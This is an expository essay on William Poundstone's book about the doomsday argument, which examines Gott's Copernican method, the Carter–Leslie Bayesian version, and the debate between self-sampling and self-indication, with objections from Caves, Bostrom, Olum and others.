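# William Poundstone on the Doomsday Argument and Its Critics: Self-Sampling, Self-Indication and the Reference Class

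## What is the doomsday argument, and how does Poundstone get 760 years?

According to the doomsday argument, our place in the order of all human births raises the probability that humanity will end relatively soon. If our species settles the galaxy, trillions of people will live after us and we will have been among the very first humans, whereas if it dies out within a few centuries, we will be somewhere in the middle. Defenders of the argument hold that we should expect an ordinary place in the sequence, and so should consider early extinction more likely than we would from the evidence about wars, asteroids and plagues alone.

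Several people reached this idea separately. Nick Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of it but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published a rather different version in 1993. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen also had a version.

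*The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), by William Poundstone, a journalist who has written more than a dozen books, is a popular account of the dispute that followed. Little, Brown Spark published it in the United States on June 4, 2019, and Oneworld published it in Britain as *How to Predict Everything* (2019). In an FAQ for the book, Poundstone says that a good way to write popular science is to find a topic on which many smart people disagree. He calls the book "the story of an intellectual catfight" and an attempt to sort it out. According to Leon (2020), who reviewed *How to Predict Everything* for the bookseller NHBS, the first half covers the argument and the academic replies to it. The second half applies similar reasoning to extraterrestrial life, simulated worlds and the multiverse. Poundstone's short answer to how long humanity has left is 760 years, and the explanation of that number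 starts with Gott's trip to Berlin.

### Gott's Copernican method

In 1969 Gott, just out of Harvard, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. Gott assumed only that there was nothing special about the timing of the visit. If the Wall's history, from construction to demolition, is divided into quarters, someone who arrives at a random moment has a 50 percent chance of landing in the middle two. At the start of those two quarters, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past, or 24 years. At the end of them, three quarters are over and one remains, so its future is a third as long as its past, or about 2.67 years. Gott told a friend that there was a 50 percent chance of the Wall lasting between 2.67 and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott told the story to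 the science writer Timothy Ferris for a *New Yorker* article, *How to Predict Everything* (1999), which has the same title as the British edition of Poundstone's book.

This is the Copernican method, a rule for predicting how long a thing will last from how long it has lasted, assuming you observe it at no special time. It is named after Copernicus, who denied the Earth a special place in space. Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the method, gives its general form in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). For a confidence level f, the future duration lies between (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the past duration. These multipliers are 1/3 and 3 for f = 0.5, as in the Wall example, and 1/39 and 39 for f = 0.95, the level scientists usually prefer.

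*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Gott's 95 percent range for how much longer our species will last runs from 5,100 years (200,000 divided by 39) to 7.8 million years (200,000 multiplied by 39). In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott compares the implied total lifespan, between 205,000 and 8 million years, with those of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, and mammal species last about 2 million years on average.

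Gott has also tested the rule on things that end sooner. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the 95 percent limits. *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days when the paper appeared, ran for another 2,663. Of 313 world leaders in power on that same day, the rule's prediction was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open. These intervals are very wide (the top is 1,521 times the bottom), so a high success rate does not mean that the method can predict precisely when something will end. Gott also names cases where the rule does not apply, such as a marriage observed at the wedding, because the guests are there precisely to see it begin.

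### From years to births

The method also has a one-sided form, in which the probability that a thing's future will be at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). With Y = 1 the probability is one half, so a thing always has even odds of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Applied to the 200,000 years of our species, this gives even odds of at least another 200,000 years. Poundstone's figure of 760 years is about 260 times smaller because he measures our past in births instead of years.

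Population has grown so much that picking a random person from human history is very different from picking a random moment. Few people were alive during most of those 200,000 years. The physicist Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), estimates that about 10 percent of all humans ever born were alive at the time. Bostrom therefore argues that anyone applying Gott's method to humanity has to measure time on a "population clock", which ticks once for every birth. Your position on this clock is your birth rank, your number in the order of all human births, which is about 100 billion for people alive now.

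Treating your birth rank as a random draw relies on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption (SSA). This is the principle that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in some set, called your reference class. Here the reference class is all humans, past, present and future, though who belongs in it is disputed. Bostrom motivates the assumption with an example in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*. A hundred people each sit in their own cubicle. Ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red, and nobody inside can see which they have. If everyone bets on blue, 90 of them win. If everyone tosses a coin instead, about 50 do. So it seems sensible for each person to be 90 percent confident of sitting in a blue cubicle, just as they would be about a person picked at random.

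Poundstone's essay *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity* (2019) starts from demographers' estimate that about 100 billion people have been born so far. If I am a random human, there is a 50 percent chance that I am in the second half of all the people who will ever be born, in which case no more than another 100 billion will follow. About 130 million people are born each year, and at that rate the next 100 billion births would take about 760 years. (Exact division gives 769, but the estimates are too rough to justify a third digit.) On page 271 of *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone calls the result "a median birth-clock Copernican prediction translated into years".

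The argument predicts a number of births, and converting that number into years requires assuming that births continue at 130 million a year. If the rate fell to half that, the even-odds point would move to around 1,540 years. Nielsen made this objection, and Poundstone accepts it but finds little comfort in it, since a sharp fall in births might mean a global catastrophe with a handful of survivors. Bostrom mentions the less grim possibility that people could live much longer, which could spread the same number of births over millions of years. The result also depends on the count of past births. Olum and Bostrom both use 60 billion, which at Poundstone's birth rate would give about 460 years. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion and 132 million births a year, which puts the midpoint near 890 years and the middle 50 percent of the distribution between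 295 and 2,659 years.

The 760 years is a median, so the same calculation gives even odds that humanity lasts longer than that, possibly much longer. Under the one-sided rule, with births held constant, humanity has a one in four chance of lasting more than about 2,300 years and a one in twenty chance of lasting more than about 14,600. (With the higher count of past births, the one-in-twenty point is 17,100 years, the figure in Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*.) The chance of extinction within about 85 years is one in ten. Poundstone says he was surprised by how often people react to the 760 years with relief, because they take it to mean that no one they know will be affected.

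### The Carter–Leslie version

Carter and Leslie use the same fact about birth rank differently. Their version relies on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. You start with a prior, the probability you give each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. You multiply each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Then you rescale the results so that they add up to one. Each rescaled result is a posterior, the probability of that hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

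Gott illustrates this with two urns, adapting an example of Leslie's. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random, draw a ball, and find that it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000 from the large one. Since you were equally likely to choose either urn, the odds are now 100 to 1 that you have the small one. If you had picked the urn at random from a warehouse with a thousand large urns for every small one, drawing number 7 would still shift the odds towards a small urn by a factor of 100. But the odds would still be 10 to 1 in favour of a large urn.

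Bostrom's primer moves the example from balls to people. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person is created in each of a hundred numbered cubicles; if tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 are filled. You know all this, and you find yourself in cubicle 7. Bostrom says that before seeing the number, you would have given heads and tails 50 percent each. Supporters of the self-indication assumption reject that starting point, because they count your existence itself as evidence for more observers. Under self-sampling, the chance of being in cubicle 7 is 1 in 10 on tails and 1 in 100 on heads. The odds are now 10 to 1 for tails, so the probability that only ten people exist is about 91 percent.

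The last step replaces the cubicles with humanity. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that either 200 billion humans will ever live, which means extinction fairly soon, or 200 trillion will, which means something like the settlement of the galaxy. Suppose also that each possibility has a prior probability of 50 percent. Your birth rank is about 100 billion. If you are a random human, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favor of the smaller total. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the smaller total is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent.

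Any rank that could occur under both hypotheses gives the same ratio, so it makes no difference here whether 60 billion or 117 billion people came before you. The prior does affect the result. If p is the prior probability of the smaller total, Olum's version of the formula gives a posterior of p / (p + (1 − p)/1,000). A prior of 5 percent, which Bostrom uses, becomes a posterior of about 98 percent. A prior of one in a thousand becomes about even odds, and a prior of one in a million becomes roughly one in a thousand, so the long future is still very likely.

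This rise in the probability of early extinction is called the doomsday shift. The two-hypothesis example makes it look more dramatic than it need be, since anyone's real opinion will be spread over many possible population totals. Bostrom points out that considering more hypotheses changes the numbers, but those with fewer people still gain probability at the expense of those with more. Leslie stresses that the argument does not show that doom will strike soon. As a critic wrote in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, it gives no date and no particular probability, but whatever our best estimate of the risk was, we have to revise it upwards. The outcome is not fixed either, because the prior depends on actual dangers. Disarmament or a watch for incoming asteroids would lower both the prior and the posterior.

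The Carter–Leslie version has no counterpart to the 760 years. To get a date from it, you would have to supply a full set of priors over humanity's total size, and two people with different priors would get different dates. Gott's rule gives everyone the same interval because the original argument requires no prior. Leon reports that Poundstone separates the two schools on this point.

Gott later gave the rule a Bayesian derivation, using a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in a town of unknown size, sees tram number 100, and tries to estimate how many trams the town has. Jeffreys used a "vague" prior, meant for a quantity whose scale is completely unknown, which gives each total n a weight proportional to 1/n. The likelihood of seeing tram 100 is also 1/n, for any n of at least 100. Multiplying the two gives a posterior that falls off as 1/n², so the probability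 that the town has N trams or more is 100/N. There is thus a 50 percent chance of at least 200 trams. Replacing tram 100 with 100 billion births gives a 50 percent chance of at least 200 billion humans in all, which is the midpoint behind Poundstone's 760 years. A Bayesian with no idea of the scale of the human future would therefore agree with Gott, but firmer prior opinions about it would lead to a different estimate.

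## Which objections does Poundstone reject, and which version does he accept?

Poundstone initially sided with the critics. He recalls in his 2019 essay that he first thought the idea absurd, because "A prediction must be founded on data, not math!" The essay also quotes the physicist Eric Lerner, who called it "pseudo-science, a mere manipulation of numbers". In his FAQ, Poundstone says he took the argument for a classic paradox, in which seemingly sound reasoning reaches a conclusion so absurd that it must contain an error. He now believes "that there is no 'error' in Gott's version", and that "given its modest assumptions" its predictions are valid statements of probability. He doesn't find them very shocking either, since someone who has thought seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may feel that even odds on another 760 years is pretty good.

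The FAQ applies its "no error" verdict to Gott's version of the doomsday argument but not to Carter and Leslie's, though it lists both men among the people who advanced the argument. This matters because the two versions have different weaknesses, so an objection can defeat one without defeating the other.

Reviewers found the book itself less definite. RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* praises Poundstone for arguing persuasively for one point of view and then for its opposite. Kirkus Reviews says his method is to make an implausible statement and then produce evidence that it's true, "maybe". Leon (2020) enjoyed the book but thought it lacked focus and structure.

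### The twelve refutations

According to Leon, Poundstone goes through twelve of the most common refutations and explains why he thinks they fail, but Leon doesn't list them. Lerner's charge and the complaint about data are probably among them, since Poundstone brings up both in his essay. The book very likely also covers the four standing rebuttals that Scientific American names: early humans would have got the wrong answer, the choice of reference class is arbitrary, your existence is evidence for a large population, and a birth rank cannot cause an extinction.

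In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom estimates that he has met over a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another. Leslie told Poundstone that it is much easier to publish a paper saying someone is wrong than one saying someone is right. Bostrom thinks the argument ultimately fails, so he has no stake in protecting it from bad criticism, but Poundstone quotes him as saying that it "does not fail for any trivial reason" (p. 158). The replies to the next three objections are Bostrom's, and Poundstone may answer the objections differently.

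Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver argued in 1998 that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small, so your prior opinion will outweigh whatever you learn from a single birth rank. They allowed that one draw makes a big difference when there are only two urns, but thought this was an artefact of considering only two hypotheses. Bostrom replies that the number of hypotheses is irrelevant. Even the hypothesis you consider least likely on a list of any length could become nearly certain after a single observation, as long as its prior isn't zero and all the others made that observation improbable enough.

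This shows that one draw can be strong evidence, but not that ours is, so Bostrom also returns to Korb and Oliver's own example. They gave equal prior probability to 2,048 possible totals, from 1 billion people to 2,048 billion, and took our birth rank to be 60 billion. After the update, the expected total is 562 billion. Bostrom calls this a fall of over 43 percent, from 994 billion, but 994 billion is the expected number of people still to come. The expected total after discarding totals below 60 billion is 1,054 billion, so the fall is about 47 percent, which is large for a sample said to be too small to matter.

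The second objection is that a Cro-Magnon could have used the same reasoning and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agrees, and says we should expect this from a probabilistic method in exceptional circumstances. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humanity, 90 percent of them will be right, and the Cro-Magnons are among the 10 percent who will be wrong.

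Korb and Oliver tried to show that the overall record is poor too. Suppose a population dies out after 1,000 people, and each person guesses that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. 501 of them are right and 499 are wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But as Bostrom points out, "at most twice" is the tightest bet a user of the rule would accept at even odds, so it should succeed about half the time. If each person guessed "at most three times" instead, 667 would be right, and with "at most thirty times", 967 would.

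A third group of critics say that you could not have been born in another age, so it makes no sense to treat your birth rank as a random draw. Mark Greenberg argued in 1999 that we are necessarily alive when we consider our position in history, so everyone who isn't alive now drops out of the pool. Bostrom thinks this relies on an ambiguity. You must be alive at whatever time you consider your position, but you could be mistaken or ignorant about what time that is, and then you would need to assign probabilities to the possibilities. Self-sampling tells you how to assign them, and it doesn't require that you could have been someone from another age, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

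Bostrom's *FAQ* on the argument quotes an example from Leslie that helps here. An experimenter plans to rear two batches of humans, many centuries apart. One batch will have three people of one sex and the other will have five thousand people of the other sex. You learn that you are in the experiment, and you are female. You should conclude that the large batch is almost certainly the female one, since if everybody reasons this way there will be five thousand successes and three failures. It would be no use protesting that your genes are female and so you were bound to find yourself female. I think… 

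therefore I am probably in the larger batch, as Descartes might have put it. The example answers the complaint about necessity, but it differs from the doomsday argument in one way. All 5,003 people exist whichever batch is female, whereas the later humans in the doomsday argument exist only if humanity lasts.

Another of Korb and Oliver's objections affects the two versions very differently. If you number the minutes of your life from the moment you first heard of the argument, you are now at a very early minute, so the argument implies that you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom answers that your prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny, and that even a large shift would leave it small. He also shows that knowing roughly how long other people live cancels the shift altogether. Both replies depend on information about human lifespans, which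 Gott's rule cannot take into account.

### Does Gott's rule survive?

Gott's Bayesian derivation, which the tram example illustrated, starts from a prior proportional to 1/N for each total N. For any birth rank n, the probability that N exceeds kn is then 1/k, so the median total is 2n.

The 1/N prior gives the same weight to every tenfold range, so a total between 100 billion and 1 trillion is as likely as one between 1 trillion and 10 trillion. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom* (2024), instead considers a prior that treats every total from 1 to 10^100 as equally likely. The posterior is then proportional to 1/N, so any particular small total is still far more probable than a particular large one. But there are so many more large totals that half of the probability lies above roughly 10^55 people. Though Bostrom considers uniform priors of this sort highly implausible,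 the example shows that the median of 200 billion depends on the prior as well as on birth rank.

In *The Doomsday Argument Is Doomed*, a reply to an essay by Poundstone in the Wall Street Journal, the statistician William Briggs makes a similar complaint. He says you can deduce from your birth rank only that the total is at least that large. If you already know that a bag holds exactly 20 balls and you draw number 1, Gott's rule would still make you 95 percent confident that it holds fewer than 20. Briggs calls it cheating to make up a prior for the total. That seems too harsh, since every forecast has to start from some prior, but the need for one does mean that Gott assumes more than he appears to.

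Caves goes further and argues that the original argument, which uses no prior, predicts nothing. In a large collection of things that began at random times and are still in progress, half are in the first half of their existence, however long each one lasts. So if you pick one without knowing its age, there is a 50 percent chance that it will last at least as long again. But once you learn its age, you have to compare it with other things of that age, and their prospects depend on what they are. For example, if you know that everything in the collection lasts exactly 100 years and yours is 30 years old, it has 70 years left.

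A claim that is true of a group may not hold for a member whose age is known. It is uncontroversial that half the crowd at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives. But Gott's rule also implies that a one-month-old baby there has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before tomorrow's game, and that a 60-year-old has an even chance of reaching 120. Bostrom's answer to the Cro-Magnon objection likewise counts people of every birth rank together, so it can't by itself justify a prediction for someone who knows their own rank.

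In 1999 Caves offered to bet on this. He listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department, and for each of the six over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at 2 to 1 odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 in total. Gott said that he didn't do bets, and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott's second reason is good, but it is hard to reconcile with his predictions about the Berlin Wall and humanity, whose ages he knew.

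Caves also thinks that the derivation from the 1/N prior is wrong. He works with the total duration, T. The chance of finding something in progress at a random moment is proportional to T, so finding it in progress multiplies the prior by T. Learning its age then divides by T, which leaves the original prior with the durations already exceeded ruled out. Getting Gott's rule this way requires a prior of 1/T², which Caves says is reasonable only if the phenomenon has no identifiable time scale, but dogs and most human institutions have one.

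Leon reports that Poundstone's book presents Caves's criticism that leaving out priors works only for processes with no characteristic duration, and that most real processes have one. In a reader's review, lahosken says the book calls it silly to use the rule on *Homo sapiens* when we have fossil evidence about how long species last. The review is weak evidence of what Poundstone thinks, and it is hard to reconcile with page 271, where he gives 760 years as his standard answer.

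The fossil evidence makes a large difference. If our species lasted another 1.8 million years, reaching the mammal average, about 234 trillion more people would be born at today's birth rate. Gott's rule, applied to births rather than years, gives that a chance of about 1 in 2,300. It can be reasonable to doubt that other mammals are a good guide to a species with nuclear weapons, but that doubt also relies on information the rule ignores.

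This is why Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, calls Gott's version "incorrect". He imagines a terrorist who has explosives in his truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist would be foolish to predict Stonehenge's future from its age. Bostrom says Gott could restrict the rule to cases where we lack other relevant information, but we know a great deal about humanity, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. Gott applies it anyway and concludes that the probability that we will colonize the galaxy is about one in a billion.

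As an example of what else we know, Schwarz imagines a population of bacteria that has doubled every hour for the last few days and now stands at 100 million. You would expect it to keep growing for a while, and the growth of the human population similarly favors futures with many more people. But we also have reason to think that our exponential growth will end soon, and Schwarz admits that it's really hard to say how to weigh these considerations against each other.

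Some people object that we know too much about ourselves to count as random. Bostrom replies that a ball drawn at random from an urn is still random after you have read its number and examined it under a microscope. Facts about your passport or genome are likewise irrelevant to how many humans there will be. But population growth and nuclear arsenals are relevant, so Bostrom's reply doesn't help Gott. The Carter–Leslie version takes them into account through the prior.

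Poundstone's best defense is the phrase "given its modest assumptions". If it makes his claim conditional, he is saying that someone who knows their birth rank, but has no idea of the scale of the human future, should give even odds that the total number of humans ever born will be under 200 billion. Caves more or less agrees, since he says Gott's rule is your best bet when you can't identify any time scales. Read this way, the claim contains no error. But anyone who reads the news knows something about humanity's prospects, so the 760-year figure is a starting point to revise using everything else we know, and a poor forecast if left alone.

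### Does Poundstone also accept the doomsday shift?

Gott's numbers don't settle this, because they can be reached with or without a doomsday shift. If the prior probability of N total births is proportional to 1/N, learning your birth rank weights each total by a further 1/N, which is the shift Carter and Leslie defend. With Caves's prior, which for births would be proportional to 1/N², learning your rank only rules out the totals we have already passed. In both cases, the chance that the total will exceed k times your birth rank is 1/k.

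Which route is right for humanity depends on whether Caves's extra factor applies. Gott could have visited Berlin before the Wall went up, so finding it there was some evidence that it would last a long time. But no human can observe humanity before it begins or after it ends. The factor would still apply if, as supporters of the self-indication assumption believe, you might never have existed and were more likely to exist in a larger population.

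On page 273, Poundstone reports that Bostrom puts the probability of long-term survival at three in four and does not think a doomsday shift is justified, without saying whether he agrees. The book's closing passage gives a better hint of Poundstone's own view. He writes that a long human future may have to be earned by being smarter, wiser, kinder, more careful and luckier than before, and that "the first rule of defying the odds is to never deny the odds". This suits the Carter–Leslie version better than Gott's. Taken literally, Gott's rule gives us a 1 percent chance of being in the first 1 percent of humanity whatever we do, and Bostrom's *FAQ* calls it absurd to conclude that we can't improve the odds. Care and wisdom can make a difference only through the prior, which the Carter–Leslie version includes.

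Better priors do not make the shift any easier to accept. Schwarz suggests a case with only two possibilities, in which we have built a device that will either kill everyone or ensure our interplanetary survival for millions of years. It will kill us if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and nobody has been able to measure that digit, so 50 percent each is a sensible prior. Yet if we then update on our early birth rank in the Carter–Leslie way, we have to be almost certain that the digit is even.

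## Does the fact that you exist cancel the doomsday argument?

In Schwarz's example, you start out 50 percent confident that the digit is even, update on your early birth rank, and end up almost certain. Some critics think this leaves out an earlier piece of evidence, your own existence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. If one hypothesis implies twice as many people as another, and you have no other reason to prefer either, you should consider the first twice as probable. Bostrom explains that a larger population has more "slots" that you could have been born into.

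Bostrom named the self-indication assumption, but the idea is older. He credits the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks with first using something like it against the doomsday argument, though not very transparently, in 1992. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed in 1994 that the effects of existence and birth rank cancel exactly. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the cancellation independently in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They agree that, given that we exist, our existing now favors an early end, but they think that our existing at all favors a late one. Olum, who circulated his paper in 2000 and published it in 2002, was the first of this group to answer the main objections to self-indication.

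In *Reasoning About the Future*, Dieks (2005) argues that it is a mistake to assume our ordinary estimates of the risk ignore our place in history. If you say there is a 5 percent chance of a fatal catastrophe in the next two centuries, your estimate already relies on knowing which centuries those are. To ignore your place in history, you would have to imagine forgetting the date, and then your estimate ought to change drastically. Learning the date again would return you to 5 percent. Dieks insists that this follows "without invoking" self-indication. But a defender of the doomsday argument will ask why forgetting the date should make a long future more probable, if not because a long future has more people in it whom you might be. In an earlier paper, *The Probability of Doom* (2001), Dieks called the argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates a prior to a posterior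 without establishing what either should be.

### The two shifts

Suppose again that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that the smaller total has a prior probability of 5 percent, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of the larger. The larger total includes 1,000 times as many people, so under self-indication your existence raises those odds to 19,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favors the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, as before, which returns the odds to 19 to 1 and the probability of the smaller total to 5 percent. Carter and Leslie would have put that probability at 98 percent.

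The same thing happens with any prior. Taking your existence into account multiplies the probability of each total N by N, and taking your birth rank into account divides it by N, so the prior stays the same except that you can rule out totals we have already passed. Olum concludes that the risk of extinction is whatever you would estimate from the actual dangers.

The arithmetic is uncontroversial, so the dispute is over whether to make the first adjustment. Olum's main argument for making it is a thought experiment much like Bostrom's cubicles. God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Before you look at your room number, Bostrom and Leslie would put the probability of tails at 50 percent, while Olum would put it at 99 percent. If you then find you are in one of the first ten rooms, Bostrom and Leslie would be 99 percent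 sure of heads, and Olum would return to 50 percent.

Olum then describes two experiments on which he thinks everyone can agree. In the first, an experimenter tosses the coin and draws subjects at random from a huge pool of volunteers, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Being called is strong evidence for tails. In the second, she has promised to include you whichever way the coin lands, so you learn nothing from being there, and a low room number is strong evidence for heads. Olum thinks that coming into existence is like the first experiment. The experimenter can promise at most ten people a place if the coin lands heads, so if there are a thousand subjects, at least 990 were included without that promise. In God's coin toss, everyone is in the same position, and nobody has any reason to think that their existence was guaranteed.

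Bostrom replies that you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, and that there is no pool of possible people waiting to be called. A volunteer who isn't called can find that out, but nobody can find out that they don't exist. The two cases do differ in this way, but it is less clear that the difference matters. A volunteer who has been called can also reason that everyone in a numbered room was called, and would still be wrong to ignore the evidence for tails.

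Olum also points out an odd jump in the view he rejects. Suppose that God creates ten billion people if a coin lands tails and fewer if it lands heads. If heads produces nobody, you can be certain of tails, because you exist. If heads produces one person, Bostrom and Leslie would put the probability of heads at 50 percent, so adding a single person raises it from zero to one half. Self-indication avoids this jump, because the same change raises the probability only to about one in ten billion.

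### What happens to the 760 years

Self-indication only returns the Carter–Leslie version to its prior, but it undermines Gott's version more. Gott's prior is proportional to 1/N. Multiplying by N to account for your existence gives every total the same weight. Dividing by N to account for your birth rank then gives a posterior proportional to 1/N, instead of Gott's 1/N².

This small change removes the prediction of 760 years. Every tenfold range of totals above 100 billion now has the same weight, without end, so the weights add up to infinity and there is no median. You could get a median by setting an upper limit on the number of people, but then the limit would determine the answer. With a limit of 10^17 people, the median total is 100 trillion, which is about 770,000 years of births at today's rate. Raising the limit a millionfold raises the median a thousandfold.

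A believer in self-indication can still arrive at 760 years by using Caves's steeper prior, 1/N². Under that prior, each tenfold range is only a tenth as probable as the one before it, so the prior is already pessimistic before anyone considers birth rank. In his 2019 essay, Poundstone makes no adjustment for his own existence. A Bayesian who wants to keep the 760-year figure must either reject self-indication or defend the steeper prior, and neither seems as modest as the "modest assumptions" Poundstone mentions.

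Olum criticizes Gott on similar grounds, but in terms of time instead of births. He thinks Caves's extra factor needs no philosophical defense when the subject is a wall or a play. He illustrates this with a radioactive nucleus, which has the same chance of decaying in the next hour however old it is. If you start from the known distribution of lifetimes and correct only for the chance of finding the nucleus at its present age, you will underestimate how long it has left. You get the right answer if you also account for long-lived nuclei being easier to find.

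Olum also thinks that nobody really believes Gott's prior. Gott had suggested cutting it off at 10^5,000,000 years to stop the weights adding up to infinity. With that cutoff, the Berlin Wall would have had a one-in-a-million chance, on the day it went up, of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

To explain why Gott did so well on Broadway, Olum looked up the running times of shows that opened there between June 1970 and May 1990. The most common runs lasted around 50 to 100 days, and longer runs became rarer roughly in proportion to 1/T^1.7, where T is the length of the run. That is close to the 1/T² prior that gives Gott's predictions once you include the extra factor, so his two mistakes nearly cancel for long-running shows, but not for new ones. By Gott's rule, a show that has been open for four days has a 97.5 percent chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data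 the figure was only 78 percent.

Olum thinks a sensible prior for humanity's future has two peaks. We may destroy ourselves fairly soon, but if we survive the present danger, we will probably colonize the galaxy and last a very long time. He adds that the number of people who lived before we had the technology to destroy ourselves has little to do with whether we will use it.

### The presumptuous philosopher

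If you don't know your birth rank, nothing cancels the boost that self-indication gives to large populations. Bostrom's best-known objection relies on this. He imagines that in the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. The first theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely to be true.

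Knowing your place among humans wouldn't help here, because what matters is your place among all observers in the universe. Nobody in this case knows that, and we don't know it today either. If one theory has infinitely many observers, self-indication would even make that theory certain. Bostrom thinks it absurd that you could settle such a question just by noticing that you exist.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right, provided the two theories started out equally likely. If a single agreed theory described many universes, some of them a trillion times larger than others, you would expect to be in one of the large ones. Olum doesn't see why the reasoning should change when only one of the universes is real.

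He also suggests that the two theories might not start out equally probable. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. If you refuse, you presumably think the chance of being paid is below one in ten. You would also refuse if he promised ten million dollars, so you must think the chance of getting it is below one in ten million. Your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised payment rises. Perhaps we should likewise consider a theory improbable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Self-indication would then only make the two theories equally probable.

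Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), find this unconvincing. The simple theories that scientists prefer are those with few independent assumptions, and implying a great many electrons doesn't count against a theory. Cosmologists don't object to an enormous universe, and most of them probably think ours is infinite.

They then change the example so that a penalty on size makes no difference. The universe is now equally large on both theories, but on one of them observers are a trillion times more densely spread. The philosopher bets $10,000 to $1,000 on the denser universe, and the experiment then favors the other theory. The result has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but he began with odds of a trillion to one for the denser universe, so his odds are still a million to one and he accepts the same bet again.

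Bostrom and Ćirković point out that if Olum instead penalized theories for their number of observers, the penalty would undo self-indication. In the human case, a total of 200 trillion people would start out a thousandth as probable as a total of 200 billion. Your existence would make the two totals equally probable, and your birth rank would then shift the odds 1,000 to 1 towards the smaller one, restoring the doomsday argument. This rules out the alternative Olum proposed and leaves him with his first answer, that the philosopher is right.

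Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher is completely unreasonable, but denies that self-indication leads to the philosopher's conclusion. Monton argues that any sufficiently specific fact about you can serve in place of a birth rank. Monton's example is being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute of April 9, 2002. If exactly one observer fits that description on either theory, your chance of being that observer is a trillion times smaller on the theory with more observers, which cancels the boost self-indication gives that theory. But a trillion times more observers should also make it more likely that somebody fits any given description, and Monton has to stipulate that it doesn't.

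More recently, Matthew Adelstein (2024) has defended self-indication by accepting the philosopher's reasoning and attacking the alternatives. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese*, he argues that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the doomsday argument. If a larger population is no more likely to include you, but makes it less likely that you would be early, then being early is evidence for a smaller one. Adelstein imagines that humanity faces few threats apart from a nuclear device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. The chance of a 47 is 2 percent, but if the two possible totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion people, the doomsday shift raises it to about 95 percent before the generator has run.

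Self-indication never produces this kind of confidence about a future chance event, because birth rank cancels it. It can make you very confident about things that are already settled, such as which physical theory is true, but Adelstein doesn't find that strange. We are confident that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because of evidence that exists today, and your existence is evidence too.

Adelstein also argues that self-sampling has its own version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. In his example, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all of them much like us. A philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong because we would be very unlikely to come so late. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only self-indication has absurd consequences, but it doesn't make the original philosopher's reasoning more sensible.

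To show that he *is* sensible, Adelstein imagines a googolplex of eggs, one for each possible person. Either all of them will hatch or only a few million will. If yours hatches, you have excellent reason to think they all did. This would clearly be right if you had spent a few seconds inside the egg wondering whether it would hatch, and Adelstein thinks it can't matter whether you did. Bostrom could answer that it matters a great deal, because someone who wondered inside the egg was once unsure of hatching and then found out, but nobody was ever unsure of coming into existence. Like Olum's pool of volunteers, the egg example is persuasive only if you already think of possible people as candidates for existence.

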